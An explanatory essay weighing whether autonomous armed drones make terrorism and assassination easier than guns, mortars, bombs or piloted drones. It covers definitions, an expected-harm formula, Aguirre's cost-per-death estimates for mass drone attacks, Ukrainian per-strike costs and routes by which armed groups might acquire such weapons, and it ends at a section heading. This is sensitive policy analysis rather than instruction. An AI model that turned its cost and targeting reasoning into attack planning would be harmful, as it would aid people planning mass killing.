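# Do autonomous weapons make violence easier than guns, mortars and improvised bombs do?

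## The weapons compared and what counts as added risk

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some have existed for decades, such as the automated guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could react. The debate about terrorism, crime and insurgency concerns a much smaller machine, an armed drone that flies to an area, finds a person or vehicle there and attacks on its own.

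Some researchers expect such drones to make killing easier for individuals and for non-state armed groups (violent organisations outside government, such as insurgencies, terrorist groups and cartels). Others reply that guns, mortars, homemade bombs and drones with a human pilot already serve these attackers well enough. Even if both sides agreed on what the weapon can do, they could still disagree about the risk, because it also depends on what the attacker would have done without the weapon.

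### What makes a weapon autonomous

States did not agree on a common description of lethal autonomous weapon systems until 4 September 2026, when a group of governmental experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report by consensus in Geneva. The report describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The convention has 128 member states, according to the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

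The American definition is older and much the same. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further help from an operator (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The similar wording has not ended the argument over what the term means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written six weeks before the Geneva agreement, complains that no one can agree on it.

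The Geneva description defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair said on the record that what matters is what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. So a drone that can choose its own targets counts as autonomous even when its owner steers it by hand. This definition may suit a treaty, but it is less useful for estimating risk, because an attack that a person flies by hand does the harm of a piloted attack, whatever else the drone can do.

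The description also doesn't always make clear what counts as part of the weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, describes a hypothetical network in which one sensor spots a possible target, a computer elsewhere processes the data and a third machine fires. The parts that make up "the weapon" can then change from one attack to the next, and people may be unable to identify them in advance. This is a difficulty for an army with thousands of linked sensors, but it hardly arises for a cartel with a dozen drones.

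### From the piloted drone to the swarm

Software can take over some of the tasks in an attack without taking over all of them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists finding and tracking possible targets, identifying them, pointing them out to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot and homing in on the target at the end (CNAS, 2021). Soldiers call the whole sequence the kill chain. A weapon's autonomy depends on which of these tasks people have handed over to software, and the choice of target matters most.

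A piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a person steers to its target by radio or cable. The pilot finds the target, decides to attack it and flies the drone there, leaving almost nothing to the machine. The cheapest common type is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, which the pilot flies using live video from the drone's camera. The US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover munitions that an operator guides remotely, and it also excludes mines and unguided munitions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

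Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. For example, a pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the drone keeps heading for it even if the video link drops. Under the definitions in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), such a drone is semi-autonomous, like "fire and forget" missiles, which also steer themselves but engage only targets a human operator has selected.

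A drone is autonomous when it picks the target itself. One sent to attack any truck it finds in a valley is autonomous, but one sent to attack a particular truck the operator has marked is not. The United Nations transcript shows the Geneva chair drawing the line in about the same place. The chair's description covers a system that is given a category and left to determine which objects in it to strike, but not one that attacks only a specific group of targets chosen by the people planning the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. How small a category can get before it counts as a specific target remains a matter of judgement, and a drone maker could probably argue some products either way.

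A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other. Fifty drones that take off together, each with its own pilot or fixed route, are not a swarm, though news reports often call them one. Coordination and target choice are separate functions, and software can do one without the other, so a swarm does not necessarily rank above a single drone that picks its own target. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe Ukrainian units that by 2025 were using AI systems in which one operator chooses the target and a group of drones works out the strike among themselves. They call this the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. When they wrote, in August 2026, swarms that select and attack targets with no human input had not yet appeared in operational use.

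### Firearms, mortars and homemade bombs

A firearm is the simplest weapon in the comparison. One person can carry and fire it, and at close range it takes little practice. The shooter can keep killing for as long as they are free to act, but has to be within sight of the victims and, before long, of the police.

A mortar is a short tube that lobs explosive shells over obstacles, so its crew can fire from a distance and behind cover, often at targets they cannot see. The shells scatter, so hitting anything smaller than a military base or a block of houses generally takes training and someone to watch where they land. Mortars are military weapons, so few people outside war zones can get one.

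An improvised explosive device (IED) is a homemade bomb that somebody places, carries or drives to its target. Except in suicide attacks, the attacker can be far away when it goes off. But making one takes skill and can kill the maker, and somebody has to get it to the right spot unnoticed. Once in place, the bomb cannot follow a victim who takes another road.

Some IEDs, like landmines, go off when a person or vehicle comes near, without anyone deciding at that moment who will die. Killing this way is therefore old, and even quite poor insurgencies can do it. Unlike a landmine, an autonomous drone can move, search and tell one kind of target from another. A piloted drone can already do all of this, using a person's eyes and hands. It lets an attacker strike from roughly as far away as a mortar crew and with roughly the aim of a gunman, so an autonomous drone has a much smaller advantage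 over it than over any of the older weapons.

### What keeps people from killing

A barrier to violence is anything that stops or deters a would-be attacker. Some barriers are practical, namely the weapon's price, access to it (someone may be able to afford a gun but not find a seller), and the skill to make it work. The risk of dying in the attack or going to prison afterwards can also deter an attacker, as can the strong aversion most people have to killing. A common argument is that distance weakens this aversion, and that letting a machine make the final choice might weaken it further, but the aversion is much harder to measure than a weapon's price.

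Organised groups can also have political reasons for restraint. Kempkey and colleagues note that groups with close ties to a local population hold back from indiscriminate violence because it could alienate the communities that supply their recruits, money and legitimacy. They also argue that knowing how to build a weapon has rarely been the only obstacle to catastrophic terrorism, since groups still needed materials, testing and enough organisation to carry out an attack. This argument concerns very large attacks and applies only partly to a single assassination, for which one angry person with a rifle may need hardly any organisation.

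A weapon that lowers one barrier to violence tends to raise another. A roadside bomb exposes the attacker to much less danger than a gunfight, but someone has to know how to make it. An autonomous drone doesn't need a good pilot, but it does need working software, and a group will need programmers until it can buy or copy that software.

Lowering a barrier to violence adds attacks only to the extent that it was the last thing stopping someone. A gun owner who knows how to shoot and would never kill anyone will not start killing because drones got cheaper. Someone who wants to kill a politician and has the money, but is afraid of dying in the attempt, might attack if a drone reduced that risk. A long list of barriers that a weapon lowers therefore does not by itself show that the weapon is dangerous.

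### Added risk and its three baselines

A weapon's added risk, or marginal risk, is the harm expected when the weapon is available minus the harm attackers would have done without it. A count of people killed by drones does not measure this, because some of the victims would otherwise have been killed with a gun or a bomb. Switching from one weapon to another, called substitution, adds harm only if the new weapon does more harm than the old one would have.

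Everything then hangs on the words "without it". There are at least three worlds to compare with, and they give different answers.

The broadest comparison is between autonomous weapons and conventional ones such as rifles, mortars and improvised bombs. It counts as added risk everything an autonomous drone can do that these weapons cannot, including flying, seeing from above and pursuing a moving target. This comparison is fair for an attacker who has no other way to get a drone, but misleading for anyone who could buy a piloted drone instead, because piloted drones have most of the same advantages.

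Comparing autonomous weapons with piloted drones shows what artificial intelligence contributes to the threat, because the advantages they share cancel out. That contribution is whatever the software does that a pilot cannot do, or that would take more pilots than the group has. It could be small for a single attack on one house and large for an attack with hundreds of drones at once.

A third comparison is between a world where states mass-produce autonomous weapons and one where they do not. It concerns the supply of weapons more than any one attacker's choice among them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, and that senior defence officials have said the country may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do. Weapons mass-produced for armies can end up with other users. In its *Working Paper Submitted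 to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for the Geneva talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns, based on experience with other weapons, that non-state armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, and that criminals or terrorists may also use them.

Autonomous weapons could reach armed groups through copying as well as through theft and black-market sales. Kempkey and colleagues give the example of the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone. The United States captured one, worked out how it was made and fielded its own version, called LUCAS. Analysts worry that Iran could do the same with captured American drones and pass the improvements to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. The more autonomous weapons there are on battlefields, the more there are to capture. This route is plausible, but the example only documents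 one state copying another's drone, and the spread to armed groups is still a warning.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding what. A police force that already plans for piloted drones wants to know what changes when drones no longer need a pilot. A diplomat negotiating limits on production wants to compare a world in which states produce autonomous weapons freely with one in which they limit production. That comparison is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe the world with limits. It also covers much more than terrorism, since states would use the weapons themselves.

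### Attempts, success and severity

For terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues use a formula that they describe as standard in risk assessment:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × severity

Attempts are the number of attacks people try to carry out in a given period. The success rate is the share of those that work. Severity is the average harm from a successful attack. The formula has been applied to catastrophic attacks, but it works equally well for a shooting or a single drone strike. Added risk is the product of attempts, success rate and severity with the weapon available, minus the same product without it.

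In the formula, the barriers of cost, access, personal danger, fear of capture and moral aversion mostly affect how many people try. Skill affects both the number of attempts and the success rate. Kempkey and colleagues judge that combat know-how that spreads from war zones is likely to raise the success rate of later attacks but unlikely to raise the number of attempts, because it improves execution without changing motivation. They think AI help with planning probably raises both, by giving more people the competence to try.

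The added risk from autonomous drones depends heavily on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty attackers use autonomous drones, 40% of them succeed, and each successful attack kills four people. That makes 20 × 0.4 × 4 = 32 deaths. The table compares this total with four baselines, which are also invented.

| What the twenty would have done otherwise | Deaths without autonomous drones | Added deaths |
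|---|---|---|
| All use conventional weapons; 30% succeed, killing 4 each time | 24 | 8 |
| Ten use those weapons; ten do not attack | 12 | 20 |
| All use piloted drones; 35% succeed, killing 4 each time | 28 | 4 |
| All use conventional weapons; 30% succeed, killing 6 each time | 36 | −4 |

The same twenty attacks, with the same 32 deaths, can mean twenty extra deaths, four extra deaths, or four fewer. As the last row shows, drones would save lives if they drew attackers away from a weapon that kills more people per successful attack, though a count of drone victims would still show 32 dead.

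The 20 added deaths in the second row have two sources. Ten people who would not otherwise have attacked kill 10 × 0.4 × 4 = 16. The ten who only switched weapons succeed 40% of the time instead of 30%, which adds 10 × 0.1 × 4 = 4. With these numbers, new attackers add four times as many deaths as better weapons for existing attackers. Estimating added risk therefore requires some idea of how many people the existing barriers hold back, which is very hard to find out because people who never attack leave little trace.

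One of the three terms can also fall as another rises. People who attack only because it has become easy may be less committed or less competent than those who would have attacked anyway. If the ten newcomers succeeded 20% of the time, they would kill 8 people instead of 16, and the added deaths in the second row would drop from 20 to 12. When the terms rise together, the increases multiply. A weapon that raised attempts, success and severity by a fifth each would raise expected harm by about 73%, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is roughly 1.73.

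An average of eight added deaths could come from a slight rise in the success of many small attacks, or from a 1% chance of one attack that kills 800. The formula gives the same result for both, but a government would hardly treat them as the same problem. The prospect of a rare, very large attack is a big part of why swarms worry people more than single drones do.

Kempkey and colleagues say that their judgements about the formula cover only the direction in which a term moves, not how far it moves. When they call a rise in the success rate "highly likely", they mean they are confident that it goes up, and they warn readers not to conclude that the effect is large. In the invented example, a rise from 30% to 31% and a rise from 30% to 60% would both fit that judgement. If all twenty attackers would have attacked anyway, the smaller rise adds less than one death and the larger adds 24. Kempkey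 and colleagues also assume that armed groups do get access to capable AI systems, and they do not forecast when that will happen.

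## The case that autonomous weapons make violence easier

People who expect autonomous weapons to make violence easier make two arguments, often in the same article. The first is about mass killing. If a drone needs no pilot, a handful of people can launch as many drones as they can buy, and kill on a scale that used to take an army. The second is that targeted killing becomes easier, because a machine that finds its own victim removes much of the danger, dread and need for skill that hold back would-be assassins. In the formula for expected harm, mass killing would mainly increase severity, while easier targeted killing would mainly increase the number of attempts.

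Much of the publicity for both arguments came from a small group of people. It includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, physicists who helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. They and their colleagues first set out the case in the years up to 2020, when armed groups had only begun to use drones.

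### The film and the reply to its critic

In November 2017 Russell and the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which terrorists obtain tiny explosive drones. *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* (Ware, 2019) describes a scene in which thousands of the drones fly into British lecture halls and hunt people who have shared certain political posts. By 2019 more than three million people had watched the film. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* traces the idea back to a novel by Stanisław Lem.

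Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, called the film "very much science fiction" in a critique that CNAS (2017) published in part. Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and their colleague Ariel Conn replied a month later with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2018), which is still the fullest short statement of the mass-killing argument. Because nobody has to supervise each weapon, they write, "essentially unlimited numbers can be launched by a small number of people". They call this an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy. That is true in the narrow sense that the number of pilots no longer limits an attack. Money, factories, storage and defences still limit it, by an amount that can't be worked out from logic alone.

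Russell and colleagues also argue that autonomy would shift power away from states. A state can attack with thousands of tanks or aircraft, or with tens of thousands of soldiers. An armed group can match that scale only with autonomous weapons, and it isn't bound by the treaties and trade ties that restrain most governments. An arms race between states could therefore benefit armed groups most, even if they took no part in it.

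As evidence, they pointed to two American systems. The Switchblade, a small drone designed to kill people, was already in mass production, and in 2016 three fighter jets released 103 Perdix micro-drones that flew as a coordinated group. The reply makes clear that neither was an autonomous weapon, since the Switchblade needed a radio link and the Perdix drones carried no weapons. The examples showed that the parts existed separately and that the Pentagon was paying to bring them closer together. The claim that someone would combine them into a cheap weapon for killing crowds was a forecast about an arms race.

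The best-known claim in the reply by Russell and colleagues is that lethal micro-drones would probably cost less to buy than AK-47s if commercial manufacturers made them in large quantities. They write that the drones would also cost far less to use, because a rifle needs a person who has to be trained, housed, fed, equipped and transported. They add that ISIS had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, probably enough to buy millions of such weapons on the black market if they were for sale there. At $1,000 each, even two million would use up the whole budget, and ISIS also had to pay fighters and run towns. The claim about AK-47s also depends on mass production, and people who repeat the claim often leave out that condition.

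Russell and colleagues doubted that defences would arrive in time. They cite the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940 and 1941, when the British government had as strong a motive to stop an air attack as almost any government has had. They write that after 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were no more than 1.5% effective, worse than nine months earlier. This is a fair warning about the first months of a new threat, but weak evidence about what defenders can do with several years' notice.

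### One person, many weapons

The film and the reply both depend on the idea that autonomous weapons are scalable, meaning that an attacker can do more harm just by having more of them. According to the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016), their main strategic effect comes more from this scalability than from fighting better than soldiers do.

Aguirre has turned this into a definition. For him, the mark of a weapon of mass destruction is that one person, with very little supporting organisation, can use it to kill many people directly. Guns, tanks and aircraft fail this test because the deaths they cause rise roughly in line with the number of people using them. The institute's campaign site makes the same point in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*: an army that buys twice as many guns also has to recruit twice as many soldiers to fire them, whereas a single person can activate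 a swarm of any size. The premise amounts to a simple product:

deaths = attackers × weapons each attacker can use at once × deaths per weapon

One person can use about one rifle or FPV drone at a time. Suppose, as a made-up example, that ten people each fly one piloted drone and half the drones kill one person each, so five people die. If the same ten people could each launch a thousand autonomous drones with the same success rate, 5,000 would die. A pilot can fly one drone after another, but the first explosion warns everyone else, so the number of weapons in the air at once matters a great deal.

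Recruiting fewer people also helps the attacker because any recruit might talk, lose their nerve or turn out to be an informer. Ware makes the related point that a few people launching many weapons from far away leave less of a trail.

The premise that killing more people takes more attackers fits bombs less well than guns. A bomb's death toll depends on its size and where it goes off, and hardly at all on how many people planted it. Timothy McVeigh had very little help with the truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. Small groups can already kill hundreds. If the argument is right, autonomous weapons would let them kill thousands and choose their victims.

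Critics worry about autonomous weapons' ability to select victims almost as much as about the scale of the attacks they allow. Russell told the news agency AFP that someone could order such weapons to kill anyone who fits a description, by age, gender, ethnic group or religion (Fichou, 2025, *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*). Aguirre thinks this selectivity makes them more likely to be used than nuclear weapons. They would leave a city standing and ready to occupy, and an attacker who believes that certain people deserve to die might have fewer qualms about a weapon that is supposed to kill only them. Software that sorts people by appearance would make many mistakes, but someone planning an ethnic massacre may not care much.

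In 2022, Russell wrote in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that companies were already putting on displays with more than 3,000 small drones. A central computer controls those drones, however, and only a quadcopter about half a metre across could then carry the processors and power needed for full autonomy. He expected special-purpose chips to shrink the autonomous drones to a few centimetres, and swarms to become capable of causing tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions. The displays show that one team can keep thousands of drones in the air, but flying a fixed pattern over an empty field is much easier than finding people in a city.

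### Four hundred dollars a death

In 2020 Aguirre put a price on mass killing. He assumed that, with near-future technology and large-scale manufacture, a small lethal drone could cost $100. If half of the drones kill someone, each death takes two drones, or $200. He then doubled the cost to allow for delivering the drones to their targets:

cost per death = price × 2 ÷ success rate = $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400

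At that rate, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. Aguirre compared this with a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on the centre of San Francisco, which would kill an estimated 200,000 people. A warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. At $80 million, it would also cost $400 per death, but a country would first have to spend billions developing it. He concluded that the drones would be about as cost-effective as nuclear weapons to make and use, and far cheaper to develop.

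The top row of this table uses Aguirre's figures. The other rows repeat the calculation with invented figures to show how much the answer changes.

| Price per drone | Share that kill | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Cost per death | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 200,000 | $400 | $40 million |
| $500 | 50% | 200,000 | $2,000 | $200 million |
| $100 | 10% | 1,000,000 | $2,000 | $200 million |
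| $500 | 10% | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1 billion |

A state, or an organisation as rich as ISIS was in 2015, could afford even the bottom row, but it is far beyond the means of a lone attacker or an ordinary terrorist cell. The argument therefore holds even if the price is wrong by a large amount, though it depends on somebody making and moving several hundred thousand drones.

The weakest number in Aguirre's calculation is the 50% success rate, which he applies to the last drone as well as the first. The rate would probably fall as an attack went on, because some drones would chase the same person, people would run indoors, and police or soldiers would start to respond. Critics add that most people are inside a building or a vehicle at any given moment. The calculation also leaves out the cost of writing and testing the software, building the factory, and keeping 200,000 weapons secret. An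 attacker who bought finished drones would avoid most of the development costs but would still have to keep the weapons secret.

Figures from Ukraine allow a partial check of Aguirre's $400 figure. Robert Brovdi, who commands the country's Unmanned Systems Forces, says his forces spend under $1,000 for each Russian soldier they take out of action. DroneXL (2026), drawing on a profile in The Economist, gives $878 in materiel, and RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs* (2026) gives an average of $918 over the previous year. *What happens when war gets automated?*, published by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, concludes from figures like these that Ukraine's drones are almost at Aguirre's $400.

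But the Ukrainian figures may not measure deaths. UNITED24 Media reports about $882 per confirmed strike on enemy personnel, and a soldier can survive a strike. If half of those hit died, the cost per death would be about $1,760. The figures also come from the force that carried out the strikes. On the other hand, Russian soldiers at the front expect drones and use jammers, nets and camouflage against them. A crowd of civilians has none of these defenses, so killing civilians could well be cheaper.

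*Scaling to autonomous war drones* puts the cost at $878 to $1,000 in 2026, down from around $1,650 in 2024. Extending that trend to 2030 gives $270 to $400, which would bring Aguirre's number within reach. But two data points are a weak basis for a projection, and the article calls this an aggressive scenario because the other side will keep adapting.

The number of people involved is the more instructive comparison. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces verified strikes on 90,470 enemy personnel over eleven months, not far from the 100,000 deaths in Aguirre's example. At $882 each, the materiel for those strikes would have cost about $80 million, twice his $40 million. But the strikes took a whole branch of the Ukrainian military, which DroneXL puts at roughly 2% of the army's headcount, and the $80 million does not include wages. The drones are already cheap, but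 the people needed to use them are scarce. This fits the mass-killing argument, but Ukraine has not yet tested the crucial step, which is removing the people. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, 2025) reports that, as of late 2025, humans still piloted Ukraine's drones because AI remained unreliable in conditions unlike its training data.

### Why mass killing needs a factory

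Russell said in 2019 that the barrier between a working prototype and a massacre is mass production. His colleagues who work on drones had told him they could build a machine that enters a building, finds a particular person and kills them "as a class project", he said in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*. No spy agency could find everyone who builds a few drones, but a factory turning out hundreds of thousands is much harder to hide. He thought swarms could become as easy to get as assault rifles if mass production stayed legal, which is a large part of why he wants a treaty.

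The drones for a mass attack would then have to come from a government or an arms manufacturer, directly or at second hand. When a critic pressed him, Aguirre agreed that for attacks that kill more than a thousand people, smaller states that make or buy the weapons are a far greater risk than a rogue terrorist organisation. He worries that terrorists will get the weapons because manufacturers sell to states and states lose control of what they buy. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* makes the stronger claim that once major military powers start production, the weapons will soon appear on the black market and then reach terrorists and warlords.

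Ware thinks terrorists could realistically get autonomous weapons in three ways: developing their own, buying them, or picking up technology that leaks from private companies. The main difficulty for an armed group is scale. Its own engineers might produce dozens of drones, since components such as small aircraft and facial recognition are already on sale, but hundreds of thousands would have to come from someone else's production line. Ware quotes a French defence executive who says that going from single drones to swarms needs no new invention, only "time and scale".

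Russell wrote in 2022 that there seems to be no obvious way to stop people from making small numbers of autonomous weapons at home, but that these would not pose a very different threat from small numbers of piloted drones, which armed groups can already use easily. He thought that either kind might raise the civilian death toll of an atrocity from two figures to three. He saw the "real threat" in large numbers of autonomous weapons. The best-known advocate of the mass-killing argument therefore agrees with the sceptics about most attacks that an armed group could carry out with weapons it made itself.

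He allowed one exception, assassination. Authorities have no signal to jam or trace when a drone needs no communication link, so killing from a distance "could become more of a problem". The argument about targeted killing starts from this exception, and it would hold even if no government ever mass-produced autonomous weapons.

### Four obstacles to killing one person

Aguirre lists four things that usually stop one person from killing another: technical difficulty, fear of being caught, physical danger during the attack, and an innate moral aversion to killing. He argues that a programmable autonomous weapon reduces or removes all four. If the weapons spread, assassinations and terrorist attacks become more feasible, and dramatically more feasible if any of the four obstacles currently limits their number.

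Ware covers many of the same points from the terrorist's perspective. He expects terrorist groups to want autonomous weapons because they are cheap, leave little trace and are effective, although under effectiveness he mostly discusses the attacker's safety.

An attack still takes technical skill when software does the aiming and flying. Engineers at Berkeley could build such a weapon as a class project, but most people who want to kill a politician would find it much harder. An attack becomes much easier for them only when they can buy the weapon or copy a working design. Ware cites a February 2018 report that predicted widely available products would give low-skilled attackers abilities that used to require expertise. He also quotes Tegmark, who expected small killer drones to cost little more than a smartphone.

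To show how autonomous weapons could reduce the fear of being caught, Tegmark imagined an assassin who gives a drone the target's picture and address. The drone kills the target, then destroys itself so that nobody learns who sent it. An autonomous drone does have an advantage here over a piloted one, whose radio signal can lead back to the operator. But police also solve murders by looking at purchases, camera footage, threats and old grudges, and an assassin with an obvious motive would still be a leading suspect.

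Ware's most dramatic claim is about the danger to the attacker, whom he describes as "essentially invulnerable". He quotes the defence writer P. W. Singer, who observed in 2012 that people would no longer have to be suicidal to carry out attacks that once required it. This could bring in people who are willing to kill but not to die, presumably a much larger group than suicide bombers. But most of this safety comes from distance, which piloted drones also provide. Singer was writing when fully autonomous drones were still a long way off.

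The argument about moral aversion is the most speculative of the four. The 2018 report that Ware cites suggests that AI gives attackers anonymity and more psychological distance from the people they harm. An autonomous drone plausibly gives more distance than a piloted one, because an FPV pilot watches the victim on a screen almost until impact, while the owner of an autonomous drone need not watch at all. However, some killers want to see their victims, and neither Ware nor Aguirre measures how much the added distance would matter.

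Although a few more assassinations would add little to the world's total of violent deaths, Aguirre argues that societies react so strongly to assassination and terrorism that the damage can go far beyond the deaths. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and he puts their economic cost in the trillions of dollars, on top of the surveillance and wars that followed. On this view, severity has to include how governments and the public respond, which makes it larger and much harder to predict.

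Ware is less sure of the danger than his argument might suggest. He calls the likelihood of a killer-robot attack on the United States low, then calls the threat imminent in the next sentence. The spread of the technology could be imminent while a mass attack remains unlikely, but he doesn't separate the two.

### Groups that can live with mistakes

Brian Fishman gives the most careful recent version of the targeted-killing argument. He directed research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and later led Facebook's work against terrorists and other dangerous organisations. He declares a commercial interest in the subject, as co-founder and chief strategy officer of Cinder, which sells safety infrastructure to AI firms. That is a reason to examine his forecast closely, though his reasoning can be judged on its own.

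Fishman (2026) argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* that three problems with weapons that pick their own targets will generally restrain states more than terrorists. Such a weapon may hit the wrong thing, it may fail after someone has spent a lot of money on it, and its owner faces political, social and moral consequences if it kills the wrong people. Many terrorist groups accept imprecise weapons, use cheap ones and attack undefended civilians, so they can tolerate a machine too crude for a respectable army.

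Such a machine does not need the most advanced software. Fishman expects armed groups to rely on open models, AI systems that anyone can download, modify and run on a fairly simple device without a company monitoring them. He thinks drones with such models could already tell vehicles apart by size, and people by skin tone, clothing or gender. That ability would not be enough for most military decisions, and it might fail at the front in Ukraine, where both sides hide and use countermeasures. But he thinks it could be disastrous if someone who didn't mind hitting the wrong people used it in a civilian setting.

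This is one answer to the common view that autonomous weapons are still too unreliable to worry about. How reliable a weapon needs to be depends on the user, and some users will accept very low reliability. But Fishman's point applies best to groups that have no close ties to a local population or that regard a whole population as the enemy, and someone who doesn't care who dies gains little from a weapon that can choose its targets. The users with the most to gain are those in between, who want to hit a certain type of person or vehicle but can tolerate many errors.

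Fishman also disagrees with the emphasis on spectacular attacks. He notes that AI has made good programmers better, but has also made mediocre ones good and let people who can't program build software. He expects the same with violence: "Raising the capability floor is as revolutionary as blowing away the ceiling." Terrorism has always relied on fairly small attacks with outsized political effects. So a new weapon can matter even if it kills no more people per attack, as long as it lets less capable people carry out attacks they couldn't before. He cites the AK-47 as a precedent because it changed the world without being a weapon of mass destruction.

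Russell and Fishman disagree about small numbers of autonomous weapons. Russell thinks a few home-made autonomous drones are not very different from a few piloted ones, while Fishman thinks they are the neglected part of the problem because of who might be able to use them. Who is right depends on how much skill a piloted attack takes. If almost anyone can learn to fly an FPV drone well enough, Russell is right, and autonomy only slightly increases what an unskilled attacker can do. Fishman has the better case if flying one takes long practice.

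Fishman thinks "autonomous or semi-autonomous attacks" by terrorists are inevitable and will likely happen "within the next few years", though he gives no numerical probability. He does not expect terrorists to be the first to use the technology. He and his colleagues wondered in 2007 why al-Qaeda was making so little use of social media, and three years later it was using them in earnest. His forecast would include attacks by drones with terminal guidance, so it could come true without any machine having chosen a victim. He wrote most of the article in late 2024, so part of his "few years" had passed when it appeared in March 2026.

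### The arguments in 2025 and 2026

The main claims have changed little since the film. In February 2025 Russell told AFP that small autonomous weapons are the most dangerous kind, because terrorists can buy them "by the million" and carry out enormous massacres. He was repeating the mass-killing argument of 2018 but left out its condition that someone is selling the weapons in such numbers, and he named no such seller. In July 2026 Felix Choussat of the Center for AI Safety restated the argument in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. His thesis is that most of the necessary technology already exists and the remaining work is to put it together.

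In February 2026, after the AI company Anthropic had refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War, Tegmark combined both arguments in one sentence. He said that fully autonomous weapons would easily proliferate and put cheap weapons "of assassination and mass destruction" into the hands of non-state actors and adversaries. In the same statement (Future of Life Institute, *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum*, 2026), he called current AI systems unpredictable and brittle. The two claims seem to conflict, since a brittle weapon should be a poor tool for terrorists. Fishman's argument resolves most of the conflict for small attacks, but it helps less for an attack with 200,000 drones, because a low success rate multiplies the number of drones that somebody has to make.

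The four people who replied to Scharre have since turned to a wider range of concerns. Conn's contribution to the 2025 collection with Boyd and Trabucco deals with human control and accountability. She observes that armies could deploy far more autonomous weapons than they have soldiers, but her concern is how commanders could stay responsible for them. Aguirre's latest study for the institute is about superintelligent AI. Russell's warning in November 2026 about giving weapons to billions of people referred to open AI models that could help users create biological weapons, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). None of this is a retraction of their case about drones, but it suggests that drones are no longer their only example of how small groups could kill on a large scale.

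Newer evidence often concerns drones in general. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, argues that cheap sensors, open-source software and off-the-shelf aircraft have drastically lowered the barrier for armed groups. It reports that such groups have used drones in at least nine African countries. This supports the claim that drones spread quickly once they are cheap, but it doesn't show that autonomy helped, because a person can fly any of them.

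Founders Pledge calls slaughterbots a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields, but Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. The closest recent case may be a Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Citing The New York Times, Rosenquist (2026) writes in *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* that the drone's onboard AI reportedly chose the object to strike. The target seems to have been an object rather than a person, however, and the attacker was a state.

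Forecasters have a mixed record so far. An earlier Founders Pledge report on autonomous weapons cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of the chance that such a weapon would assassinate someone by 2025, and none did. Forecasters there now give a 75% chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside military conflict before 2035. That would be serious, and it would fit what Fishman expects. But 50 deaths over several years is far fewer than 100,000, and is within the range that Russell thought armed groups could reach with piloted drones.

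## The case that they add little to weapons already available

Sceptics think armed groups would gain very little from autonomous drones, because they can already kill dozens of people with piloted ones. An attacker can fly a drone themselves to kill one person, or use a rifle or a lorry to kill a crowd. Only an attack with thousands of drones needs autonomy, and sceptics doubt that terrorists could obtain or coordinate that many.

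The best-known sceptic is Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. He is not enthusiastic about the weapons, and Slashdot's *'Don't Fear the Robopocalypse'* quotes him as saying that humans should stay involved in decisions to use lethal force as far as feasible. A critic who reviewed the subject online in 2019 and debated it with Aguirre a year later makes the most detailed sceptical arguments about crime and terrorism. Readers of Choussat's article revived the dispute in July 2026.

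The two sides mostly agree about the engineering, though some doubters have questioned the technology. Russell (2022) recalls that arms control groups used to expect autonomous weapons in 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". He writes that all the component technologies existed by 2015. Scharre's doubts do not depend on a slower timeline. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018), he wrote in reply to Russell and colleagues that people who agree on what is feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because so much depends on politics and institutions.

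### Four assumptions behind the film

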